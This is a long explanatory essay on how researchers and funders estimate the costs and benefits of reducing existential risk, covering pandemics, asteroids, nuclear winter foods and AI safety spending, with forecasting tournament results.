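- A reduction of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
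- At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government ignores everyone born later. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious figures. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

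The assumed reduction is a judgement, and they offer no measurement to support it, but it does not have to be very accurate. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points (six basis points). By this test, a reduction of one basis point is worth about $65 billion to the United States.

The pandemic measures have better support than the rest because the case for them doesn't depend on an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, the risk is roughly 1 percent a year, and lowering it to 0.8 percent is worth about $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

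The calculation is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on AI research, because the package contains at most $1 billion a year for AI safety and governance, and donors already expect to give more than that in 2026. A bigger AI programme might pass the same test, but Shulman and Thornley did not evaluate one.

Ord raised two objections when Shulman and Thornley posted their paper on an online forum in 2023. The first was that a package of measures can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of the measures would fail it individually. If the total benefit is only moderately larger than the cost, a government that judged each measure separately would probably drop several of them. The second was that the argument works badly outside the United States. Britain has a fifth of the people, and its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefit to Britain would be about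 1/25 as large. On the cautious figures, that is roughly $26 billion, compared with the package's $400 billion cost.

Thornley answered that each measure would probably pass on more realistic assumptions, and that countries could share the cost. Ord noted that cost-sharing agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they benefit everyone. Ord's objection about Britain seems right for any country acting alone. It matters less for AI research, because that research is cheap compared with a national network for detecting pathogens and every country could use the results.

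### What a democracy can ask of its citizens

Longtermists have an argument that would justify much higher spending. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people may live good lives in the future, so extinction would be an overwhelming loss even beyond the deaths it caused. Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments cannot use this argument to set policy, because it would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk.

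Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might then do. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose inhabitants train to restart civilisation and never come out. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

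They also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures already pass it and later ones add less. Suppose that an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation if it does, so that the existential risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of an outbreak, lowering the risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network then halved the chance that an outbreak would destroy civilisation, it would lower the risk by only another quarter of a point.

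Some measures do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not push governments beyond what the public supports.

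Ord disagreed with much of this. He argued that someone can value future people equally without committing to unlimited sacrifice. Most people believe that foreigners matter as much as their compatriots, yet they accept limits on what a government may take from its citizens to help foreigners. Longtermists can accept similar limits. When Ord wrote, the world spent a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risk. He made the modest proposal that it spend at least 100 times more, and perhaps 1 percent of output in the long run. He also saw nothing undemocratic in politicians appealing to the interests of future generations, since voters often admire leaders who persuade them of something new.

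Thornley conceded that some longtermist arguments do not lead to extreme sacrifices, but replied that they do not establish where a government should stop. An official needs to know how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Cost-benefit analysis gives a number, while Ord's 1 percent is a judgement about what seems proportionate. Ord is right that longtermists can be moderate, but so far the moderate arguments have not yielded a rule that a treasury could apply.

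### Giving up consumption for safe AI

The figures are even larger when people could gain enormously from AI as well as die from it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an AI that takes over the main economic decisions and raises growth to between 5 and 40 percent a year. In one future, it reliably serves human interests for ever. In the other, it may cause extinction, either immediately because its goals are wrong or decades later because nobody can correct them. They calculate what fraction of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to be certain of the safe future.

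Even if each of these dangers has a probability of only 1 percent, they would justify giving up at least 10 percent of consumption. In the case Growiec and Prettner emphasise, with 30 percent growth, a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would justify giving up 87.5 percent. For the two 1 percent dangers, the results range from 12 percent of consumption to more than 98 percent, depending on how fast the economy grows and how heavily people discount the future.

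These fractions are a poor guide to a budget for this decade. At 30 percent growth, people in the model would be about 400 times richer after twenty years, and most of the payments would come out of that future wealth. Giving up a quarter of consumption would hurt them much less than it would hurt people today. Growiec and Prettner also assume that the payment removes the risk entirely, without estimating what this would cost or whether research could achieve it at all. Their conclusion that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal" follows only if more money would make AI safer.

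They also find that, under what they consider realistic assumptions about risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would build such an AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. This suggests that if the risk is much higher and research cannot reduce it in time, waiting to build the AI would be better than spending more on research.

### A fixed share for safety

Some proposals avoid valuing lives and instead reserve a share of AI resources for safety. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). OpenAI voluntarily promised a fifth of its computing power to safety but abandoned the promise.

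More recent proposals would make the share compulsory. Under a plan in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the government could require AI companies to use a set percentage of their computing power for outside customers and another for safety research, preferably published. The companies could use the rest to develop more capable models, so development would stop if the customers' share were 100 percent. Such ideas have gained support inside the industry, where more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools to slow AI development if this becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

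Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models where extra computing power for safety research should come from. In the model, an AI company initially uses 50 percent of its computing power to develop more capable models, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers. Within 18 months it progresses from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A regulator may move computing power to safety research, but customers can lose at most about two months' worth of service.

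Gan finds that the extra safety research lowers the company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial risk is smaller. The company should do much of the extra work early, because what it learns will protect people for the rest of the 18 months.

Taking the computing power from customers does not delay new models. Taking it from the development of new models slows progress, which leaves more time for safety research but makes customers wait for better AI. Gan finds that it should come from customers if they could use all the computing power freed when development ends, because they would then lose a lot from delay. Otherwise, some should come from development too. The answer also depends on how much a company already spends on development. One leading laboratory's accounts for 2026 attribute at least 73 percent of its spending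 on computing power to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level slowing development does less harm than taking computing power from customers.

Gan describes these numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk. Like Jones's, they depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that rate.

A fixed share grows automatically with the industry, and if every company must comply, none falls behind its competitors by being careful. But a regulator would have to tell safety research from other research. Outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power and sometimes see whether a company is training a model or serving customers. They would find it much harder to verify that a training run is for safety research, and a company could meet its quota by relabelling work it wanted to do anyway.

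A fixed share also ignores how large the danger is and how many good projects exist. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a conditional rule instead. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed such a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to useful applications of existing AI. This links the effort to the danger, although somebody still has to set the threshold and detect when a company has crossed it.

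### One percent of GDP and present spending

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and again put the average of the simulations at slightly more than 8 percent. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, nearly 170 times the roughly $1.85 billion that donors expect to give to AI safety worldwide in 2026. Even 0.18 percent of GDP, the quick estimate with its units corrected, is about $56 billion a year, or 30 times what donors expect to give. Including spending by governments and AI companies would narrow these gaps, but nobody knows by how much.

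In Jones's model the money covers anything that lowers the risk, so it does not follow that research should get $56 billion, let alone $310 billion. Governments could also pay for inspections, secure data centres or stockpiles of protective equipment. Much of the cost might be lost output rather than spending. The 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid-19 was mostly work they did not do and goods they did not buy. Slowing AI down would similarly delay growth and new medicines, which could use up a large share of GDP without any new grants.

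Willingness to pay is also only an upper limit on what a society should spend, as with NunoSempere's headphones. If $5 billion a year would pay for all the useful research, the other $305 billion should go elsewhere.

Still, a society left to itself will probably spend too little, because a safer world benefits everyone, but whoever works for it bears most of the cost and receives a tiny part of the benefit. AI companies face a similar problem. Jones compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company may reason that its rivals will build dangerous AI anyway, and that it might as well take part because it is more careful than they are.

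Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The companies that create the risk would then help pay to reduce it. But the revenue would rise and fall with chip sales, so it could easily be much more or much less than researchers could use.

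## How is the cost-effectiveness of existential-risk research estimated?

Most estimates multiply three quantities: how likely a catastrophe is, how much a given sum of money would lower that likelihood, and how many lives or years of life would be lost in the catastrophe. Dividing the sum of money by the product gives the cost per life or year of life saved. People have used this formula to reach costs from 12 cents to more than $9,000 per year of life. They disagree mainly about how much a dollar lowers the risk and whether to count people who do not exist yet.

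### What a basis point is worth

About 8 billion people are alive, so removing a basis point of extinction risk (one chance in 10,000) prevents 800,000 deaths in expectation:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, the figure NunoSempere uses for this comparison. At that price, preventing 800,000 deaths would cost $4 billion. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore prefer existential-risk work to those charities if it removes a basis point of risk for less than $4 billion.

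The comparison slightly favours existential-risk work because it counts all deaths as equally bad. Bed nets mostly save young children, who have about twice as many years ahead of them as the average person. Measured in years of life saved, a basis point is worth closer to $2 billion.

Counting future people raises the figure enormously. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) assumes that around 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives but never leaves Earth. A basis point then represents 10 billion lives, worth $50 trillion at $5,000 each, or about half of what the world produces in a year. If humanity spread through the solar system, Newberry's figure would be 10²⁷ people, and a basis point would be worth far more than all the money in existence. These sums assume that if humanity survives this century, it will also survive the dangers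 of later ones.

Whether a project looks cost-effective can depend entirely on whether future people are counted. Suppose that reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs $1 trillion. If only people alive today count, that is $1.25 million per life saved, 250 times what it costs to save a life through a health charity. If 100 trillion future people also count, it is $100 per life, which makes the same project 50 times as cost-effective as the charity.

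### Asteroids

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, used asteroid defence as an example and assumed that, without extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as our relative *Homo erectus* lasted. Extinction would then mean the loss of 16 quadrillion (1.6 × 10¹⁶) years of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give Matheny's result as about $2.50 per year of life saved.

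If the future is that large, a tiny reduction in extinction risk is enough to reach that price of $2.50 per year of life. A billion dollars has to save 400 million years of life, which it does by lowering the risk by one part in 40 million. Counting only people alive today, the same reduction would save 200 lives, at $5 million each.

Newberry updated this work with the record of real programmes, which have tracked over 95 percent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. The formula is

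cost per life = cost of detection / (chance of impact × deaths from impact × chance that a warning prevents them)

The programmes cost about $600 million. Before they began, the chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide would hit Earth within a century was about 1 in 5,000. NASA had estimated that such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity, or around 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumed a 1 in 20 chance that an early warning would prevent those deaths. These figures give a cost of $31,600 per life saved.

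For asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, Newberry used a 1 in 1.5 million chance of impact and a 1 percent chance that an impact would cause extinction. If 100 trillion future people are counted, the cost is about $18,000 per life. The cost is similar because the much larger loss is also much less likely.

Tracking the remaining asteroids would do less good, since astronomers have already found nearly all the large ones and none is on course to hit Earth. The risk for the next century is now about 1 in 120,000. Newberry estimates that tracking the rest would cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life saved, assuming that humanity would prevent every death from an asteroid it detected. If the chance of preventing those deaths is 1 in 20, as assumed earlier, the cost rises to $1.5 million per life.

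A more recent model gives a similar answer. According to the Darden School of Business's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, the Vera Rubin telescope in Chile is worth its cost for detecting asteroids if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million, and adding NASA's planned NEO Surveyor is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than $3 million. The US highway safety agency values a life at about $14.2 million. A government that uses such values should therefore pay for both, though a donor could save far more lives by spending the same money on bed nets.

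### Engineered pandemics

No disease has come close to killing everyone, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk from biological weapons and laboratories in three ways.

- **A survey.** Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2 percent for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, and 0.05 percent for a natural one.
- **Laboratory accidents.** An earlier risk assessment put the yearly chance that American research on dangerous pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would become an existential catastrophe. The risk over a century is between 0.00016 and 0.008 percent.
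- **Past death tolls.** In the records of biological and chemical terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending this pattern to attacks that kill over 5 billion, and assuming that a tenth of those would end in extinction, gives a risk of 0.014 percent per century. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.005 percent.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" bases its costs on a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. It puts the cost for a century at $250 billion. It assumes that this spending would lower existential risk by only 1 percent of its current level, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everybody would design it to defeat medical defences.

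The price per year of life is C / (N × L × R). C is the cost, N the expected number of catastrophes in a century, L the years of life lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk removed. With the 2 percent estimate from the survey:

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125

The survey's lower figure implies a cost of $5 per year of life saved. Estimates based on past death tolls range from $18 to $50, and those based on laboratory accidents from $31 to $1,600. The same spending would also prevent ordinary biological disasters, which kill tens of thousands of people, but at a cost of $250,000 or more per year of life saved. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that biosecurity money should go towards preventing the worst cases.

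They repeated the calculation with a discount rate, so that distant generations hardly count. At 5 percent a year, the survey's figures give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, within the $100,000 usually considered reasonable for health care in rich countries. The laboratory figures give $330,000 to $16 million, which is far too expensive by the same standard and no longer clearly cheaper than preventing ordinary disasters.

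### Present people and their grandchildren

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) leaves out future generations. Many people think that death harms those who die but that nobody is harmed by never being born. On this view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive. In 2018 that was 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years of life.

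Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and supposed that $1 billion would lower one year's risk by a hundredth. This would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million and save an expected 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each. When Lewis replaced the single numbers with ranges, the cost per year of life ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with an average of $9,200. The average is higher than the first estimate because the cost is very high in cases where the money achieves little. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is poor value compared with the best health charities but good value compared with extra health care in rich countries.

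One reader of Lewis's essay had made a similar calculation for AI safety and arrived at $125 per life. The reader assumed a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would reduce this risk by a hundredth, which is ten basis points, or 8 million lives. In Lewis's estimate, $1 billion reduces the risk by a hundredth of a basis point, a thousand times less. A factor of ten comes from the reader's higher starting risk. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from assuming that $1 billion achieves the proportional reduction that Lewis thought would take $1 billion a year for a century.

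In a 2023 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy asked how much existential risk a project would have to remove to compete with other charities. Duffy counted only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults die. On that assumption, a project that removes about 1.5 basis points (0.015 percentage points) of risk per billion dollars is ten times as cost-effective as buying malaria nets.

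A rough calculation reproduces this. Eight billion people over 150 years live 1.2 trillion years, so cutting the risk by one basis point saves an expected 120 million years of life. At the required 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or about $670 million per basis point, $1,000 saves about 180 years. In Duffy's model, nets save 19 years of healthy life per $1,000, so a project would roughly match nets at ten times the required price. That is about $6.7 billion per basis point, not far from the $4 billion of the simplest calculation.

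Duffy's result is a target, but it doesn't show whether any real project reaches it. To explore this, Rethink Priorities modelled twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each, with different chances of having any effect, different chances of making things worse, and different sizes of effect. The two that come closest to the target are almost equally good on average, but one is much more likely to do harm. Each has a 90 percent chance of changing the risk. If they do change it, the chance that they raise it is 10 percent for the first project and 45 percent for the second. For a donor who is even slightly averse to doing harm, the first is still worthwhile, but the second is worse than doing nothing.

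Campaigns against hen cages are another alternative, besides malaria nets. If we use Rethink's own estimates of how much hens can suffer, these campaigns did more than five times as much good per dollar as either of these two projects.

### Food after a nuclear war

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) directly compares resilient foods with research on the safety of AI that could do everything people can. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. If smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years, these foods might prevent a famine from which civilisation would never recover.

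Denkenberger and Sandberg expressed every loss as a share of humanity's long-term potential, without estimating how many people the future holds. That potential cancels out when the two causes being compared protect the same future. Each researcher chose their own inputs, and the table shows the ranges they thought 90 percent likely to contain the true value.

| Input | Denkenberger | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
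| Cost of research and planning | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which the work stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss which the work would prevent | 3–90% | 10–50% |

Round numbers from within Sandberg's ranges show how the model works. With a 0.5 percent chance of war each year, there is a 22 percent chance of war in 50 years. If a war would destroy 7 percent of humanity's potential and preparation would save a fifth of that, the expected gain is 0.22 × 0.07 × 0.2, or about 0.3 percent (30 basis points) of that potential, for around $40 million.

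Because no single set of numbers deserves much confidence, Denkenberger and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from all the ranges thousands of times, much as Jones did. With Denkenberger's inputs, which drew partly on a survey of researchers, the next dollar for resilient foods did more good than the next dollar for AI safety in about 98 percent of cases. After $100 million of spending on the foods, the figure was 84 percent. With Sandberg's inputs, the figures were 99 and 93 percent. The result reversed only when they moved the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at the same time. They say their overall confidence is significantly lower because civilisation's long-term course is hard to predict. All four work on resilient foods, though two have also published on AI safety.

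Such percentages measure how often one cause is more cost-effective than another, but not by how much. A companion paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, applied the same method to disasters that disable industry. The average cost-effectiveness in its two models differed by a factor of about 300, but both gave similar confidence that the interventions are more cost-effective than AI safety, because the less optimistic model also had narrower ranges.

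### The estimates on one scale

These results are hard to compare because some count only present people and others count millions of years of descendants. The cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point does not depend on who is counted, so the next table converts each estimate to that measure, using the estimate's own inputs.

| Estimate | Cost of one basis point |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory accidents | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
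| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past death tolls | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |
| Matheny, asteroids | $4 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Lewis, all extinction risks | $100 billion |
| Lewis's reader, AI safety | $100 million |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, with the round numbers above | $1.3 million |

The best-known estimates, at a few cents or dollars per year of life, are for some of the most expensive ways to reduce risk. They look cheap because they assume a very large number of future lives. For a donor who counts only present people, anything costing more than $4 billion is worse value than health charities, including the first five rows. However, the health systems in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's plan would also prevent ordinary pandemics, a large benefit that their figures for existential risk leave out.

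The low cost estimates at the bottom depend on assumptions about how effective the research is. Nobody has observed those effects, whereas the asteroid estimate at least starts from a known frequency of impacts.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The cost-effectiveness of research is harder to estimate than that of a telescope or a stockpile. An engineer can say roughly what a telescope will find, but a researcher trying to make advanced AI safe may be one good idea or a century away from success, and partial progress may protect nobody.

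The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for problems whose difficulty is largely unknown. In this model, each doubling of total spending has about the same chance of producing a solution, whether spending grows from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Since each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

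To use the model, an evaluator judges the probability p that somebody will solve the problem before total spending grows from its present level x to some larger amount y. Then

chance of success per extra dollar = p / (x × ln(y/x))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In an invented example, the world has spent $1 billion on a problem, and experts think there is a 30 percent chance of solving it by the time total spending reaches $8 billion. Spending would double three times, with a 10 percent chance of a solution in each doubling. The formula gives a chance of 0.3 / ($1 billion × 2.08) per dollar, so another $10 million has about a 0.14 percent chance of solving the problem. If a solution would remove an existential risk of 5 percent, the $10 million removes about 0.7 basis points in expectation, at a cost of $14 million per basis point. With the same chance per doubling, a basis point would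 cost $1.4 million if the world had spent only $100 million so far, and over $100 million once it had spent $8 billion.

The result also depends on what other people will spend later. If donors are going to bring the total to $8 billion before the danger arrives anyway, an extra $10 million today mostly raises the final total to $8.01 billion. Each extra dollar is then worth about as much as the last dollar spent, unless an earlier solution is worth more. One commenter in a discussion of the essay *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* used this point to argue that a donor who cares only about the near term might well prefer malaria nets. The commenter expected the world to spend at least tens of billions on existential risk over the coming decades, and guessed that returns at that level are 10 to 100 times lower than for the first billion. Cotton-Barratt's model gives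 a similar decline, with the next dollar at $50 billion achieving a fiftieth of what it did at $1 billion.

Donors have multiplied their AI safety spending since 2022, which should make the next dollar there less valuable and strengthen the case for funding resilient-food research over AI safety. But anyone who now thinks AI is more dangerous or more imminent than Denkenberger and Sandberg did has a reason to shift toward AI safety.

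Research can also be valuable for what it shows about other spending. If a $5 million study has a 10 percent chance of revealing that a planned $500 million programme would achieve nothing, the study saves $50 million in expectation, even if it never lowers any risk itself. For this reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend spending on better risk estimates before anyone commits large sums based on unreliable ones.

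### Counting years of research

Nobody can observe the effect of research on existential risk, so the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has compared training programmes and competitions by the years of research they add per dollar. It weights each year by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance, and subtracts the research that would have happened anyway.

A hypothetical fellowship illustrates the method. It costs $1 million and trains 40 people, 32 of whom go into safety research. Half of those 32 would have done so anyway, so the fellowship adds 16 researchers. If each stays for five years and does half as much useful work as an experienced researcher, the fellowship adds the equivalent of 40 years of an experienced researcher's work. Spending the $1 million on experienced researchers instead would add two years, at $500,000 per researcher per year, including laboratories and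 staff.

The fellowship appears to be 20 times better than hiring, but somebody has to pay the new researchers. At $250,000 a year, their 80 years of work cost $20 million. If this cost is included, the fellowship produces 1.9 weighted years per million dollars, slightly fewer than hiring. Whether to include it depends on what the field lacks. If other funders have money but cannot find people to hire, most of the fellowship's advantage is real.

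NunoSempere converted years of research into reduced risk by first guessing what the whole AI safety community has achieved. The guess was that 300 to 10,000 people, each working for three to seven years so far at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per year, have reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. That works out to $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced.

With values near the middle of the ranges, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would have cost $1 billion. If they removed 20 basis points of risk, each basis point took 500 years of research and cost $50 million. With the extreme values, a basis point could have taken anywhere from about 5 years of research to 70,000. NunoSempere prefers to guess the total effect because one researcher's effect is too small to have intuitions about. The estimate counts only good effects, though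 NunoSempere thinks the community may also have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

An older model from the Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk by one percentage point. That is 1,000 years of research per basis point, close to the middle of NunoSempere's range, and would cost £50 million at £50,000 a year. One of the model's makers, who described it under Lewis's essay, said that the assumed effect had been "pulled from the air", and later thought that the true cost was probably 10 to 100 times higher.

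### Choosing a threshold

A funder with a cost-effectiveness estimate must also decide the most it will pay for a given reduction in risk. In 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much money they would trade for a 0.01 percent reduction in existential risk. Zhang answered between $100 million and $1 billion, based on a feel for the grants then available. Another respondent multiplied 7 billion people by 0.0001 and by $5,000, the price of saving a life, to get $3.5 billion. NunoSempere also started from the price of saving lives but arrived at $70 billion or more.

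Some respondents estimated what a basis point is worth, and others estimated what a funder should have to pay for one. The price can be far lower than the worth, as in NunoSempere's example of headphones. Zhang estimated the price, which is more useful for choosing among existential-risk projects. Zhang would fund a well-supported project at $100 million per basis point and might go up to $300 million for an urgent one. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding but favoured further research. A year later, Zhang warned that the numbers were not robust and worried that people would base large decisions on them.

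SoGive, a group that advises donors, tried to derive a threshold from the number of beings that extinction would destroy. Its estimates ranged from 8 billion, the number of people alive now, to 5 × 10⁵⁵. At £5,000 per life, a one-basis-point reduction in extinction risk was worth between £4 billion and more than £10⁵⁵. Nearly everything would pass a threshold that high, so SoGive tentatively adopted £750 million (about $1 billion), the median of the answers it had collected to Zhang's question and a similar one. It suggested applying this threshold to broad categories of work, because estimates for single projects are too unreliable.

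Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the idea of a "last dollar". A foundation that plans to spend all its money eventually should make a grant today only if the grant does more good than the last dollar the foundation expects to spend. To estimate how much good that dollar would do, its staff looked for a project that could use a great deal of money. They chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and put the cost at $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk averted.

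The staff meant the figure to be conservative and expected work on AI to do better. It comes to $25,000 per present life, five times the cost at the best health charities, so it supports existential-risk spending only if future people also count. NunoSempere points out that its purpose was to compare existential-risk work with global health. A funder with a limited budget for existential risk should hope to pay much less.

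NunoSempere, whose essay SoGive commissioned, ranked ten ways to judge whether a project deserves money.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Tries different strategies in copies of the world | Impossible |
| Shapley values | Divides credit by comparing every combination of contributors | Even more impossible |
| Natural experiments | Compares, for example, applicants just above and just below a cut-off | Rarely feasible, not recommended |
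| Direct estimates of risk | Multiplies the chances of success at each step | Feasible with effort, maybe |
| Relative values | Asks several people how much better one project is than another | Maybe |
| Intermediate outputs | Counts papers, insights or people trained | Recommended |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Looks for projects that are clearly excellent or clearly wasteful | Recommended |
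| Other funders' standards | Checks whether a project beats an existing fund | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Relies on an experienced person's judgement | In moderation |
| Rubrics | Adds up scores on a checklist | Not recommended |

Rubrics are a poor way to estimate cost-effectiveness because a project with twice the score is not necessarily twice as good. Copying other funders is risky because they may have different beliefs or constraints, and some spend only about an hour on each grant.

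NunoSempere calculated two limits as sanity checks. The lower limit is about $5.4 million per basis point, which is what it would cost if the existential-risk community spent all its money and thereby removed all the risk. A funder should eagerly support anything cheaper. The upper limit is about $3 billion per basis point, based on the largest effort humanity could plausibly organise, with 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100 percent to zero. A funder should reject anything more expensive, since even the whole world could not afford to solve the problem at that price. NunoSempere's estimate for AI safety research, which a donor can always fund instead, falls mostly between these limits, at $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

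The limits are more than 500 times apart, so a funder can use them to reject hopeless projects but rarely to choose between two serious applicants. They also change with the budget. At $5.4 million per basis point, the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026 would remove about 340 basis points of risk, or two thirds of a 5 percent risk. At $1 billion per basis point, it would remove less than two basis points. A funder who doubts that one year's giving could remove 340 basis points should expect to pay more than $5.4 million for each, and should not reject every project that costs more.

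## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Any estimate of what it costs to reduce existential risk by a basis point depends on an assumed probability of catastrophe. People who have studied that probability for months still disagree by a factor of 100 or more, and they know even less about how far research would lower it.

### How far forecasters disagree

The largest attempt to find agreement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events up to two years ahead. They could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent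 and the median superforecaster at 1 percent.

The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter said 12 percent or more.

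Forecasters also disagreed about which danger is worse. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen. Ord had guessed that engineered pandemics pose more than 30 times as much existential risk as nuclear war. A funder dividing money between the two would reach opposite conclusions depending on whose numbers it used.

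In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups also expected that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

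The two groups differed over what would follow. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The groups gave similar chances that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent.

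Track records have not settled whether experts or superforecasters estimate existential risk better. By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. The experts, who worry more about existential risk, were closer on that question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and accuracy did not correlate with people's views on existential risk.

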